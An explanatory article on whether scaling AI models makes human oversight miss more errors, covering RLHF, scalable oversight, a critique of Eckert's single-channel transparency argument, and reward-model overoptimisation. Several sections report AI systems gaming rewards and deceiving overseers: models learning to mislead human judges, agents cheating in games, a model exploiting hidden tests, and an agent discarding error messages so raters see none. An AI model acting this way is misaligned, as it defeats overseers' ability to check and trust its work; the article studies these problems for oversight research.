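# Does Scaling a Model Make Human Oversight Fail More? Two-Party Feedback Loops and Independent Verifiers

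## One model, one person, and what a third party adds

Human oversight of an AI model means that people examine its output, accept or reject it, and feed their judgement back so that later output improves. In the simplest arrangement, one model, the generator, produces answers or actions, and an overseer judges them. The overseer may be a person, another AI model, or a reward model (a network trained to predict people's judgements). If the overseer has no other evidence about whether the output is right, the arrangement is a two-party feedback loop, which some texts call a "two-point" system. Developers keep making generators larger and training them harder, while a human reviewer has roughly the same time and eyesight as before. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a reviewer misses more errors as the model grows, and about how much an extra checker helps.

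*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's function uses Python's startswith() to check that the file's full path begins with the path of the safe directory. A person who can only read the code will probably find this sensible, since every file in /safedir has a path that begins that way. But so does every file in /safedir-private, which is a different directory. A symbolic link (an entry in the file system that points somewhere else) can also lead out of /safedir without the check catching it. A reader will see that the function is insecure only if they already know about flaws like these.

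Suppose the person accepts it. That acceptance can travel back by two routes, and Xiao (2026) counts both as human feedback to AI. Within the conversation, the accepted function becomes part of the text from which the model writes the next one. In development, the company may collect the judgement along with thousands of others and train the next version on them. Either way startswith() becomes a little more likely next time, and nothing inside the loop will put that right. (Xiao lists verifiability, the difficulty of checking what the system has said, among four barriers that keep people from giving good feedback.)

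A test suite is a set of small programs that call the function and compare the result with what should happen. One test creates /safedir-private, puts a file there and calls the function to open it. The function opens the file, so the person can see the failure without knowing anything about startswith(). A rival model provides only a claim that there is a bug. In the published example, a second model, which OpenAI had trained to criticise code, wrote that users could exploit symbolic links or similarly named directories, and recommended a safer check. Such critics sometimes report bugs that do not exist, but the person can use the comment to decide what to test, and making a directory to try it out takes a minute.

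How much the third party adds depends on what it checks. A test suite that tried only one file inside /safedir and one in /etc would pass the insecure function. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), human judges could run programs as well as read them, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark's own suite, written by people without a time limit, averaged 34. Running tests gave the judges slightly more evidence than a pure two-party loop would, but the tests a reader thinks up tend to be limited by the reader's understanding.

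It also matters who wrote the tests. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about how they review proposed code changes. For changes written by AI, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for changes written by people. They also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. These results are self-reported, and the survey did not measure how many bugs the reviewers caught. The shift is still reasonable, because a coding agent may have written both the code and the tests, and a test based on the same misunderstanding as the code will pass.

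*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to add an AI checker. In rater assistance, the person sees the checker's material before judging. In hybridization, the person and the checker work separately, and a rule, such as one based on the checker's confidence, decides whose verdict counts on each item. Rater assistance can lead the person to repeat the checker's mistakes, while a hybrid system fails when the checker is confident and wrong.

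### Training from human feedback and the problem of scalable oversight

The standard form of the development route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, and a reward model learned to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, adjusted the agent to score well with the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model to score well with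 it. They could then collect new rankings of the improved model's outputs and repeat the process.

The reward model gives each output a number r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A lead of one point therefore predicts a preference for A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points predicts it 88% of the time. Fitting the model means choosing r so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, but random errors are less worrying because they tend to average out. If most people prefer a tidy insecure function to an ugly secure one, the reward model learns that preference just as it would any other.

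Wen and colleagues therefore separate three quantities that the word "reward" tends to conflate: whether the output is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it correct, and the score that training uses. RLHF raises the training score, which improves correctness only as far as the three agree. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by building the third party into training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the answer rather than from anyone's preference. This suits mathematics and code, but helps little with questions whose answers nobody can look up or run.

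Research on how to supervise models when people can no longer judge the output unaided is called scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues posed the problem in 2016 as how to make good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focused on systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. They adopted Ajeya Cotra's proposal, sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result at the end. Methods that could be tested this way include debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global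 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the field as less capable systems overseeing more capable ones, and cautions that its main techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight", because "scalable" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs. That is a separate problem, and apparently a neglected one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

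### Four things that can grow

"Scaling" can refer to growth in at least four things, though people usually use it to mean a bigger model. These kinds of growth may not all affect the overseer's errors in the same direction.

Capacity is the model's size and the computation spent on pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Size and computation don't always increase together. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) recommends training small models on unusually large amounts of text when the developer plans to draw many samples from them later. A generator with more capacity may avoid the unsafe use of startswith() here, so the overseer has no error to miss. But the only mistakes it still makes may be ones that few readers would recognise.

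Optimisation pressure is how hard developers train the generator, or select among its samples, to score well with the overseer. In a two-party loop, this pressure favours whatever the overseer accepts, including convincing bad answers as well as good ones. The computation used for this kind of training has grown quickly. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model and 2.8 million on pretraining the base model, so reinforcement learning took about 5% of the total. According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), xAI reportedly used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it built Grok 4. These figures don't directly measure pressure on a human judge, because much of the recent growth is in training with verifiable rewards. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025)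 fits the pass rate to a curve that rises with training computation and then levels off at a ceiling, but whether a higher pass rate means better answers depends on the check the generator had to pass.

A developer can also use more computation per answer without changing the trained model. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more computation per answer improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pretraining, with gains that often flatten after a few orders of magnitude. Using this computation to test the path function before submitting it removes errors, but using it to write fifty versions and submit the one that a reward model scores highest is another way of applying optimisation pressure.

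The capability gap is the difference in ability between the generator and its overseer. It widens if a novice takes over the reviewing, even if the generator stays the same. It can also stay constant as the generator improves, if the overseer is a model that improves too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that treats the probability of successful oversight as a function of this gap.

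These four quantities interact. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the performance reinforcement learning can reach depends partly on the pretrained model, so the same training affects small and large models differently. Lambert notes that heavy reinforcement learning often produces longer answers, which raises computation per answer. All four quantities probably change between last year's product and this year's. Extra capacity might remove errors that the reviewer would have caught anyway, while extra pressure adds some that the reviewer will miss, and a single before-and-after figure cannot separate these effects.

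### Error rates, transparency and verifiability

"Oversight fails more" can mean two things. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts (Wen and colleagues call it the human false positive rate). The accepted-error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If e is the share of all outputs that are wrong, m the miss rate and a the share of right outputs that the overseer accepts, then

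accepted-error rate = e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)·a)

The two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 programs from each of two generators and accepts 90% of the correct ones in both cases.

| | Smaller generator | Larger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 10 | 5 |
| Correct programs accepted | 54 | 81 |
| Miss rate | 25% | 50% |
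| Accepted-error rate | 16% | 6% |

With the larger generator, the reviewer is twice as likely to miss an error, but the accepted code is much safer. Even if the reviewer accepted all ten of the larger generator's wrong programs, the accepted-error rate would be 11%, still below the smaller generator's 16%. A company shipping the code may reasonably care most about the accepted-error rate. But that rate can be low even when the reviewer catches nothing, as long as the generator is mostly right, and that may change once people give it harder tasks. The miss rate is a better measure of whether the reviewer is still catching errors.

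The overseer can also learn two kinds of things about an output. Transparency is how much the overseer can find out about how the generator reached the output. Verifiability is how well the overseer can check that the output is right without knowing how it was produced. A completed sudoku is easy to verify, and Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* uses it as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to solve. The path function is harder to verify. A single bad path proves it insecure, but no finite list of tests can establish that it "refuses every file outside /safedir", because that is a claim about all possible paths. A full record of the model's reasoning would add transparency here, but it might still persuade the reader that startswith() is fine.

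### The question in testable form

To test whether the miss rate rises with scale, researchers can give one group of overseers, with the same tasks, tools and time limit, outputs from generators that differ only in, say, capacity. Someone outside the loop has to establish which outputs are wrong, because a two-party loop cannot measure its own misses. Wen and colleagues used the full test suite for this on programming tasks. They also computed the miss rate only on questions that both of their models had got wrong, so that a difference could not come from one model failing on harder questions than the other. This design cannot separate the effect of the generator's ability from that of the capability gap, because any gain in ability also widens the gap when the overseers are held fixed.

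The second half of the question is whether a third party changes the slope. Write m(s) for the miss rate at scale s, and q(s) for the share of those misses that the third party catches and the overseer then rejects. If the third party never talks the overseer into accepting a wrong output, the remaining miss rate is

m(s) × (1 − q(s))

Suppose that without a third party, the miss rate rises from 20% to 40% as the generator grows. A third party that always catches half the misses lowers those rates to 10% and 20%, so the miss rate still doubles. If the share it catches falls from a half to a fifth as the generator grows, the miss rate rises from 10% to 32%. The third party still helps at every size, but the rise is steeper than it was without one. To keep the miss rate at 10%, the share it catches would have to grow from a half to three quarters.

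## The argument that a shared output channel costs transparency

One argument that two-party loops must become less transparent is mathematical, and the terms "two-point" and "three-point" appear to come from it. Anthony Eckert argued in 2026 that RLHF undermines itself because a model's output has to both engage the user and reveal the mechanism behind it. On Eckert's account, more engagement necessarily means less transparency. Eckert proposes "three-point RLHF", which gives each job its own channel. In a companion paper, Eckert blames the single channel for a ceiling on transparent reasoning and calls that ceiling "not a capability limit". The argument is therefore about optimisation pressure, and it gives no reason to expect larger models to be less transparent unless developers also train them more intensively to please users.

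Eckert self-published the papers on Zenodo, an open repository. An automated filter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, rejected Eckert's summary of them. The stated reason was AI-written text, which LessWrong bars first-time writers from submitting. That doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, and the theorem is short enough to check.

### The identity and its missing term

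Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. Let Y be the output, D the facts about the user that it might reflect, and M the mechanism that produced it. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about the output before anyone sees it. The mutual information I(D;Y), which Eckert uses to measure engagement, is the number of bits by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the user. I(M;Y), the measure of transparency, is the same thing for the mechanism. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Rearranged so that every term is added, Eckert's equation is

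H(Y) − H(Y|D,M) = I(D;Y) + I(M;Y) + I(D;M|Y)

H(Y|D,M) is the randomness left in the output for someone who knows both the user and the mechanism. The last term, which Eckert calls the explaining-away penalty, measures how much D and M reveal about each other to someone who has seen the output.

Suppose an assistant praises a business plan if it has judged the plan good or if the user has hinted at wanting praise. The two conditions are independent, and each has a probability of one half. An outsider who sees the praise puts the chance that the assistant judged the plan good at two in three. If the outsider then learns about the hint, the chance drops to one in two, because the hint would have produced the praise anyway. The output carries 0.31 bits about the user and 0.31 bits about the mechanism, and the penalty is 0.19 bits. So a sycophantic reply can produce a real explaining-away effect.

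The equation comes from the chain rule, by which the information in a pair of variables is what the first provides plus what the second adds for someone who already knows the first:

I(D,M;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(M;Y|D)

Applying the same rule to the information that D and Y together carry about M, in both possible orders, gives

I(D;M) + I(M;Y|D) = I(M;Y) + I(D;M|Y)

Solving this for I(M;Y|D) and substituting it into the first line gives

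I(D;Y) + I(M;Y) = I(D,M;Y) + I(D;M) − I(D;M|Y)

Since I(D,M;Y) equals H(Y) − H(Y|D,M), this is Eckert's equation with one extra term, I(D;M). The two agree only if D and M are independent. If D, M and Y are all the same coin toss, engagement and transparency add up to 2 bits, but their sum is 1 bit under Eckert's equation. The same example violates the inequality I(D;Y) + I(M;Y) ≤ H(Y), which Eckert uses in a paper on the P versus NP problem.

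Assuming that M and D are independent is a strong assumption. M must vary between answers, because no output can carry information about a constant, so it cannot be the weights of a single fixed model. M is most naturally read as the internal route that led to a given answer, such as whether the model worked it out or copied the user's guess. But a sycophantic model's route depends on what the user believes, so M depends on D in the very case that worries people. A reply such as "I went with your guess" then carries information about both.

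### Three small cases

Even with independence granted, the equation does not support the conclusions that Eckert draws from it. Let D and M be independent fair bits, and compare three possible outputs. (XOR is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.)

| Output | Engagement | Transparency | H(Y) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = (D, M) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Y = D XOR M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

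Eckert holds that the penalty is strictly positive whenever engagement and transparency share one channel, and that they always do in natural language. The first row is a counterexample, since one message carries both bits in full with no penalty. Conditional mutual information can never be negative, but it can be zero. A reply in ordinary language can also carry both, by addressing the user's preference in one sentence and giving the real reason for the answer in the next.

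The second claim, which Eckert calls the Structure Theorem, is that the penalty grows as engagement grows. But from the second row to the third, engagement rises from 0 to 1 while the penalty falls from 1 to 0. The penalty also falls as engagement rises in intermediate cases. If the model sends D with probability p and D XOR M otherwise, and labels which one it has sent, engagement is p and the penalty is 1 − p.

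In the business plan example, the penalty disappears if the assistant adds just one sentence truthfully reporting whether it judged the plan good. Transparency rises from 0.31 bits to 1 and engagement rises from 0.31 to 0.5, although the assistant still gives one reply in one channel.

The difference I(D;M) − I(D;M|Y) is known as interaction information. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that it confounds redundancy, where two sources provide the same information, with synergy, where the information is available only from both sources together. XOR is the standard example of synergy because the two input bits together determine the output, though neither alone predicts it.

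This also means that the "penalty" is not lost information. For someone who already knows D, and with D and M independent, the output's transparency is

I(M;Y|D) = I(M;Y) + I(D;M|Y)

so the penalty comes back as a gain. Users usually know their own opinions. In the XOR case, a user who knows D can work out M exactly, and a user who never hinted at wanting praise can take the praise at face value. The cost falls on an outside reviewer who reads the reply without knowing what the user wanted. (A user can only do this decoding if they know how the assistant decides when to praise, and most users don't.)

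### From engagement to training

RLHF does not maximise I(D;Y) either. Mutual information measures how strongly the output depends on the user's opinion, whether it agrees or disagrees, so a model that always contradicts the user scores as high on engagement as one that always agrees. A model that tells every user their plan is brilliant scores zero, because its output does not depend on the user. Linking RLHF to flattery therefore requires a separate argument about what the training rewards.

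*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, training increases sycophancy when the learned reward is higher on average for sycophantic answers. Using the kind of preference models that RLHF fits to rankings, the paper derives when bias in people's pairwise choices creates this reward gap. In its computational experiments, such gaps were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration tried. The paper proposes a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing, so that the trained model changes as little as possible. This penalty changes the reward but keeps the single output channel, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the channel is the root of the problem.

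Eckert counts formal proofs that RLHF amplifies sycophancy among more than 28 independent confirmations of the wider theory. These proofs concern a drift towards agreement, which several explanations predict, and they do not test the penalty. Eckert's reported confirmation on ten substrates, including quantum hardware, adds little support. When D and M are independent, the identity follows from the definitions, so any system that meets that assumption will satisfy it. How I(D;M|Y) changes in a language model during RLHF remains an open question. In a reanalysis of 3,450 welfare evaluation sessions, Eckert found that "expressive constraint" peaked at an intermediate amount of RLHF and then declined. Eckert treats this as a predicted saturation effect, but if expressive constraint tracks the penalty at all, the decline is hard to reconcile with a theorem in which the penalty only grows.

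Eckert also appeals to a theorem that Čencov proved in 1972. Roughly, it shows that the Fisher metric is the only measure of distance between probability distributions that stays the same under certain changes of description. The theorem is correct, but it does not determine how a particular model's output depends on its user, so it cannot show that the penalty is positive. Eckert also identifies the growth of the penalty with the exponents in neural scaling laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, hope to derive these laws, among other regularities, from the dynamics of training. But scaling laws already appear in pretraining, before anyone has trained the model to engage a user.

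### Longer answers and limited readers

The inequality still holds. If D and M are independent, engagement and transparency together cannot exceed H(Y). But H(Y), which Eckert calls the total channel capacity, is only the entropy of the outputs the model happens to produce, and it rises when answers become longer or more varied. If the output is one bit, telling the reader about the user leaves no room for anything else, but an answer of several thousand bits has plenty of room for both engagement and transparency.

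Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that language models' responses to benchmark questions have become longer over time. Longer responses loosen the limit, but some of the extra text may be padding, which may add entropy to the output without telling anyone more about the mechanism. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for padding that compares each answer with the shortest one that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient. Measurement is needed to find out whether models' written reasoning stays informative as the models grow, because this cannot be derived from the inequality.

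A better version of the argument puts the bottleneck in the reader. Let Z be what the overseer actually takes in, R the rate at which they take it in, in bits per second, and t the time they have. With D and M independent,

I(D;Z) + I(M;Z) ≤ R × t

The right-hand side does not depend on the generator. A longer answer raises H(Y) but gives the overseer no more time, so the substance of the answer still has to fit within the same limit.

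Estimates of R vary with what researchers count. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) measured conversational English at about 13 bits per second. An earlier estimate, cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), put speech at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The lower figure accounts for context, which helps a listener predict much of what comes next. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, their figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that it leaves out the unconscious control of movement, but they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, which includes reviewing. None of these estimates directly measures the maximum rate of careful reading,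 but they suggest that it is in the tens of bits per second rather than the thousands.

At 13 bits per second, a reviewer with ten minutes takes in 7,800 bits. Suppose an answer is exactly that long and includes one sentence that would reveal the flaw in the startswith() check. The reviewer has time to read all of it. If the next generator writes five times as much at the same density, the reviewer can read only a fifth, and if they pick passages at random, their chance of reading the crucial sentence falls to 20%. Reading the whole answer would take 50 minutes. Training for approval could lower the chance further, because it may favour answers that open with whatever reassures the reader.

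This version predicts that reviewers miss more errors when they have more material to read per minute, whatever the reason for the extra material. For example, the model might use more computation per answer, or reinforcement learning might happen to lengthen its answers. A larger model that writes equally short answers should not cause extra misses in this way. An experiment could test this by varying only capacity while holding answer length and reading time fixed. If the miss rate still rose, there would have to be another explanation, perhaps that the errors were subtler.

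The argument also predicts that good compression helps. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023) treats explanation as a compression problem. Its method groups related features of a problem into abstractions, and looks for groupings that keep as much useful information as possible with the least complexity. The paper reports an empirical link between these two quantities and people's understanding and mental workload. Readers can also fill in some gaps. *Beyond Information Amount*, on explanations of robots' actions, challenges the assumption that more information always creates more transparency, and argues that working something out can improve understanding if it is not too demanding. Both ideas depend on someone choosing well what to leave out. If the generator writes the summary and is trained on the overseer's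 approval, the summary is under the same pressure to win approval as the answer.

### What separate channels would change

Eckert claims that separating the channels eliminates the penalty. This is mathematically odd, because two channels sent together are equivalent to one channel with a longer message. If Y₁ is the reply to the user and Y₂ is a record of the mechanism, then Y is the pair (Y₁, Y₂). The first row of the table can describe one reply with two sentences or two replies with one sentence each, and the identity is the same for both.

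Separation could still help for practical reasons. Developers could use users' approval to train the reply but not the record, so training would not directly reward the generator for making the record pleasant. A second person could read the record, which would roughly double the attention available. That person would also not have to find the reasons in a text written to satisfy someone else.

The record might still be false. If the same network writes the reply and the record, training on the reply can change the record as a side effect, even though nobody rewards the record. The record is also the generator's own account, so the loop has gained a reader but no independent evidence. Even an accurate record can leave a reviewer convinced that a wrong answer is right, as with the startswith() check.

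A test suite does not need the record, because it checks what the function does. Eckert's inequality does not apply to this kind of verifiability, since it limits only what the output reveals about the user and the mechanism. An overseer can learn almost nothing about M and still reject every wrong answer. Under stated conditions, even the review of a single model has been proven able to be sound in this sense.

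## Training a generator against a fixed judge

A proof that review is sound must assume that the overseer accepts almost no wrong answers. Reward models accept many wrong answers, and a generator trained against one tends to find them. Researchers call the result overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse.

The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which the generator writes n answers and a fixed reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a developer uses this method for the path function, and the reward model scores working code highly but also gives extra points for reassuring comments. With n = 4, the winner will usually be better than a randomly chosen answer, because one or two of the four are obviously broken and score badly. With n = 10,000, hundreds of candidates get high scores for their code, so the extra points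 for comments determine which one wins. A function with a long comment on why startswith() is safe may then beat a correct function with no comments.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several effects here, of which two matter most. One is noise. If the score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed around zero, then an answer with score s has an expected quality of

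s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 3. The score is too high, but a higher score still means a better answer, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall. Quality falls only if the reward model misjudges answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think this second effect is the main cause of the decline.

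### The formulas

To say how much optimisation is too much, Gao and colleagues measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the optimised generator is to produce it than the original was, and average this over the optimised generator's answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in true quality over the starting model, their fitted curves are

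best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Quality improves faster at first when a is larger, and it starts to decline sooner when b is larger. Both a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate how many samples it takes to reach the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, R is highest at d = a/(2b) = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or just under 148 samples.

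| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, ten samples give most of the benefit, and losing all of it would take 24 million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since the developer can keep training. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, with a gain of about 1.4, and the gain falls to zero by d = 7.4. Nats from the two methods are not comparable, though, because reinforcement learning moves the generator much further for the same improvement, partly in directions unrelated to the reward.

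Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgements were too expensive to collect at this scale. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

The 6-billion-parameter model is right by definition in this set-up. R therefore measures how well the generator satisfies the simulated people, and the formulas leave out any mistakes that real people would make. This matters for one common remedy, which is to collect fresh comparisons during training and refit the reward model. If a developer divides the same distance into k stages, each with a new reward model, each stage covers d/k, and the total becomes

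R = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

In the reinforcement learning example, refitting the reward model once, halfway to the peak, would add about 0.9 to the gain of 1.4 at the peak. This assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. Even then, refitting only brings the reward model back in line with the reviewers' preferences, and reviewers who prefer startswith() will still prefer it in the second batch of comparisons.

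### Two early tests of size

Gao and colleagues also compared two generators, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, under the same small reward model of 12 million parameters. This was the most direct early test of whether capacity alone makes a fixed overseer easier to exploit, and it found that it did not. The larger generator gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. The true quality of both generators peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between score and true quality. Results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters. The comparison covered only two generator sizes, and they call this part of their work brief.

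The size of the reward model made a clear difference. As it grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, with the generator held at 1.2 billion, b fell smoothly and the peak came later and higher. (If b fell from 0.25 to 0.125 in the best-of-n example and a stayed at 1, the peak would move from 4 nats to 16 and the best gain would double.)

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, seem to have found the opposite about the size of the model being trained. They trained agents in four simulations (road traffic, a COVID response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) with nine hand-written rewards, each of which differed from the designer's true goal. The largest agents had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. With five of the nine rewards, larger agents did worse on the true goal, and in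 four of those five the drop was sudden.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small agents merge, which slows the other cars a little. Above a certain size, the agent learns to stop on the ramp and never merge. Average speed goes up because the many cars on the highway no longer have to brake, but the passengers on the ramp never complete their commutes. This change is hard to predict from the smaller agents' results.

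Pan and colleagues varied more than model size. Longer training on an Atari reward first helped and then hurt. Giving the traffic agent finer control of its acceleration left its reward about the same but made the true outcome worse. In another Riverraid task, larger agents flew better, which improved both the reward and the true score.

The two papers' results probably differ because the papers held different things fixed. Gao and colleagues compared generators at equal KL divergence, so their result is about capacity at a given optimisation pressure. Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, when the larger ones usually scored higher on the flawed reward. Some of the apparent effect of capacity in their results may therefore be due to optimisation pressure.

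The systems also had different starting points. A pretrained language model that has been trained on human demonstrations can already do the task, so extra capacity mostly gives it a better start. An agent trained from scratch needs capacity to find any strategy, good or bad. Small agents did not discover that they could stop on the ramp, whereas a language model of either size can write a longer answer. If some exploit becomes available only above a certain size, comparing two sizes a factor of five apart could easily miss it.

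### Newer evidence on capability and reward hacking

Both papers studied older models that did no extended reasoning, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves may break down once a generator can deliberately manipulate the reward model. Later work on reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted) mostly compares finished models that differ in several ways at once.

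The results on capacity are still fairly reassuring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the generator directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted them when quality was measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so here extra capacity reduced the use of a crude exploit.

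*SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding agents, which could see one set of tests while they worked but not a second set. Weak and strong models both scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, so those tests caught very few errors from any of them. Stronger models (by their score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam) did better on the hidden tests. Their accepted-error rate was lower because they made fewer errors, but even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

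Harder tasks, however, can make cheating more common. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with deliberate opportunities to cheat. For most models and games, cheating became steadily more common as the game got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and a model that could remember earlier games tended to cheat again once it had started. So a stronger model may cheat less on a given task but just as much in actual use, if people give it harder tasks because it is stronger.

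Some of the strongest models are also exceptions, so a developer can't assume that the general trend holds for its own model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. For example, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

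Computation per answer seems to affect how soon a model exploits its reward more than how much it eventually does. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained models with a deliberately silly reward and counted how often the word "absolutely" appeared. Models that reasoned before answering exploited the reward sooner, but both kinds ended close to the maximum. With an ordinary reward model, the reasoning models padded their answers no more than the others but produced more engagement bait.

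Making the overseer larger no longer seems enough to protect it from exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the reward model. Each model's average rate of preferring the good answer fell between 68% and 84%. When the alteration removed hedges, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of attack. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because their reward models differed only in size, while those in *HARVE* also came from different developers and had different training data.

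More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true quality any generator can gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. It grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

A set of M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons provide no more information about quality for further optimisation to use. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

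The test of the prediction about data used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable quality closely followed the predicted curve, in which a 500-fold increase in the number of comparisons, M, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The trend held even when random noise flipped a third of the labels, which fits the earlier point that random errors tend to average out. The generator was the same 4-billion-parameter model throughout, so these results concern pressure and the overseer's data, not the generator's size.

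### Judges who see only part of the work

In the cases so far, the overseer could read the whole answer. When an agent installs software or searches the web, the person rating it may see only a log or a final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) derives what RLHF rewards in this situation.

In their example, an agent has to install graphics software. If the installation fails, an error appears in the log, unless the agent has added code that discards error messages. An agent that skips the installation also leaves nothing in the log. A person who sees no error message has to guess whether the installation succeeded, failed with its error discarded, or was skipped.

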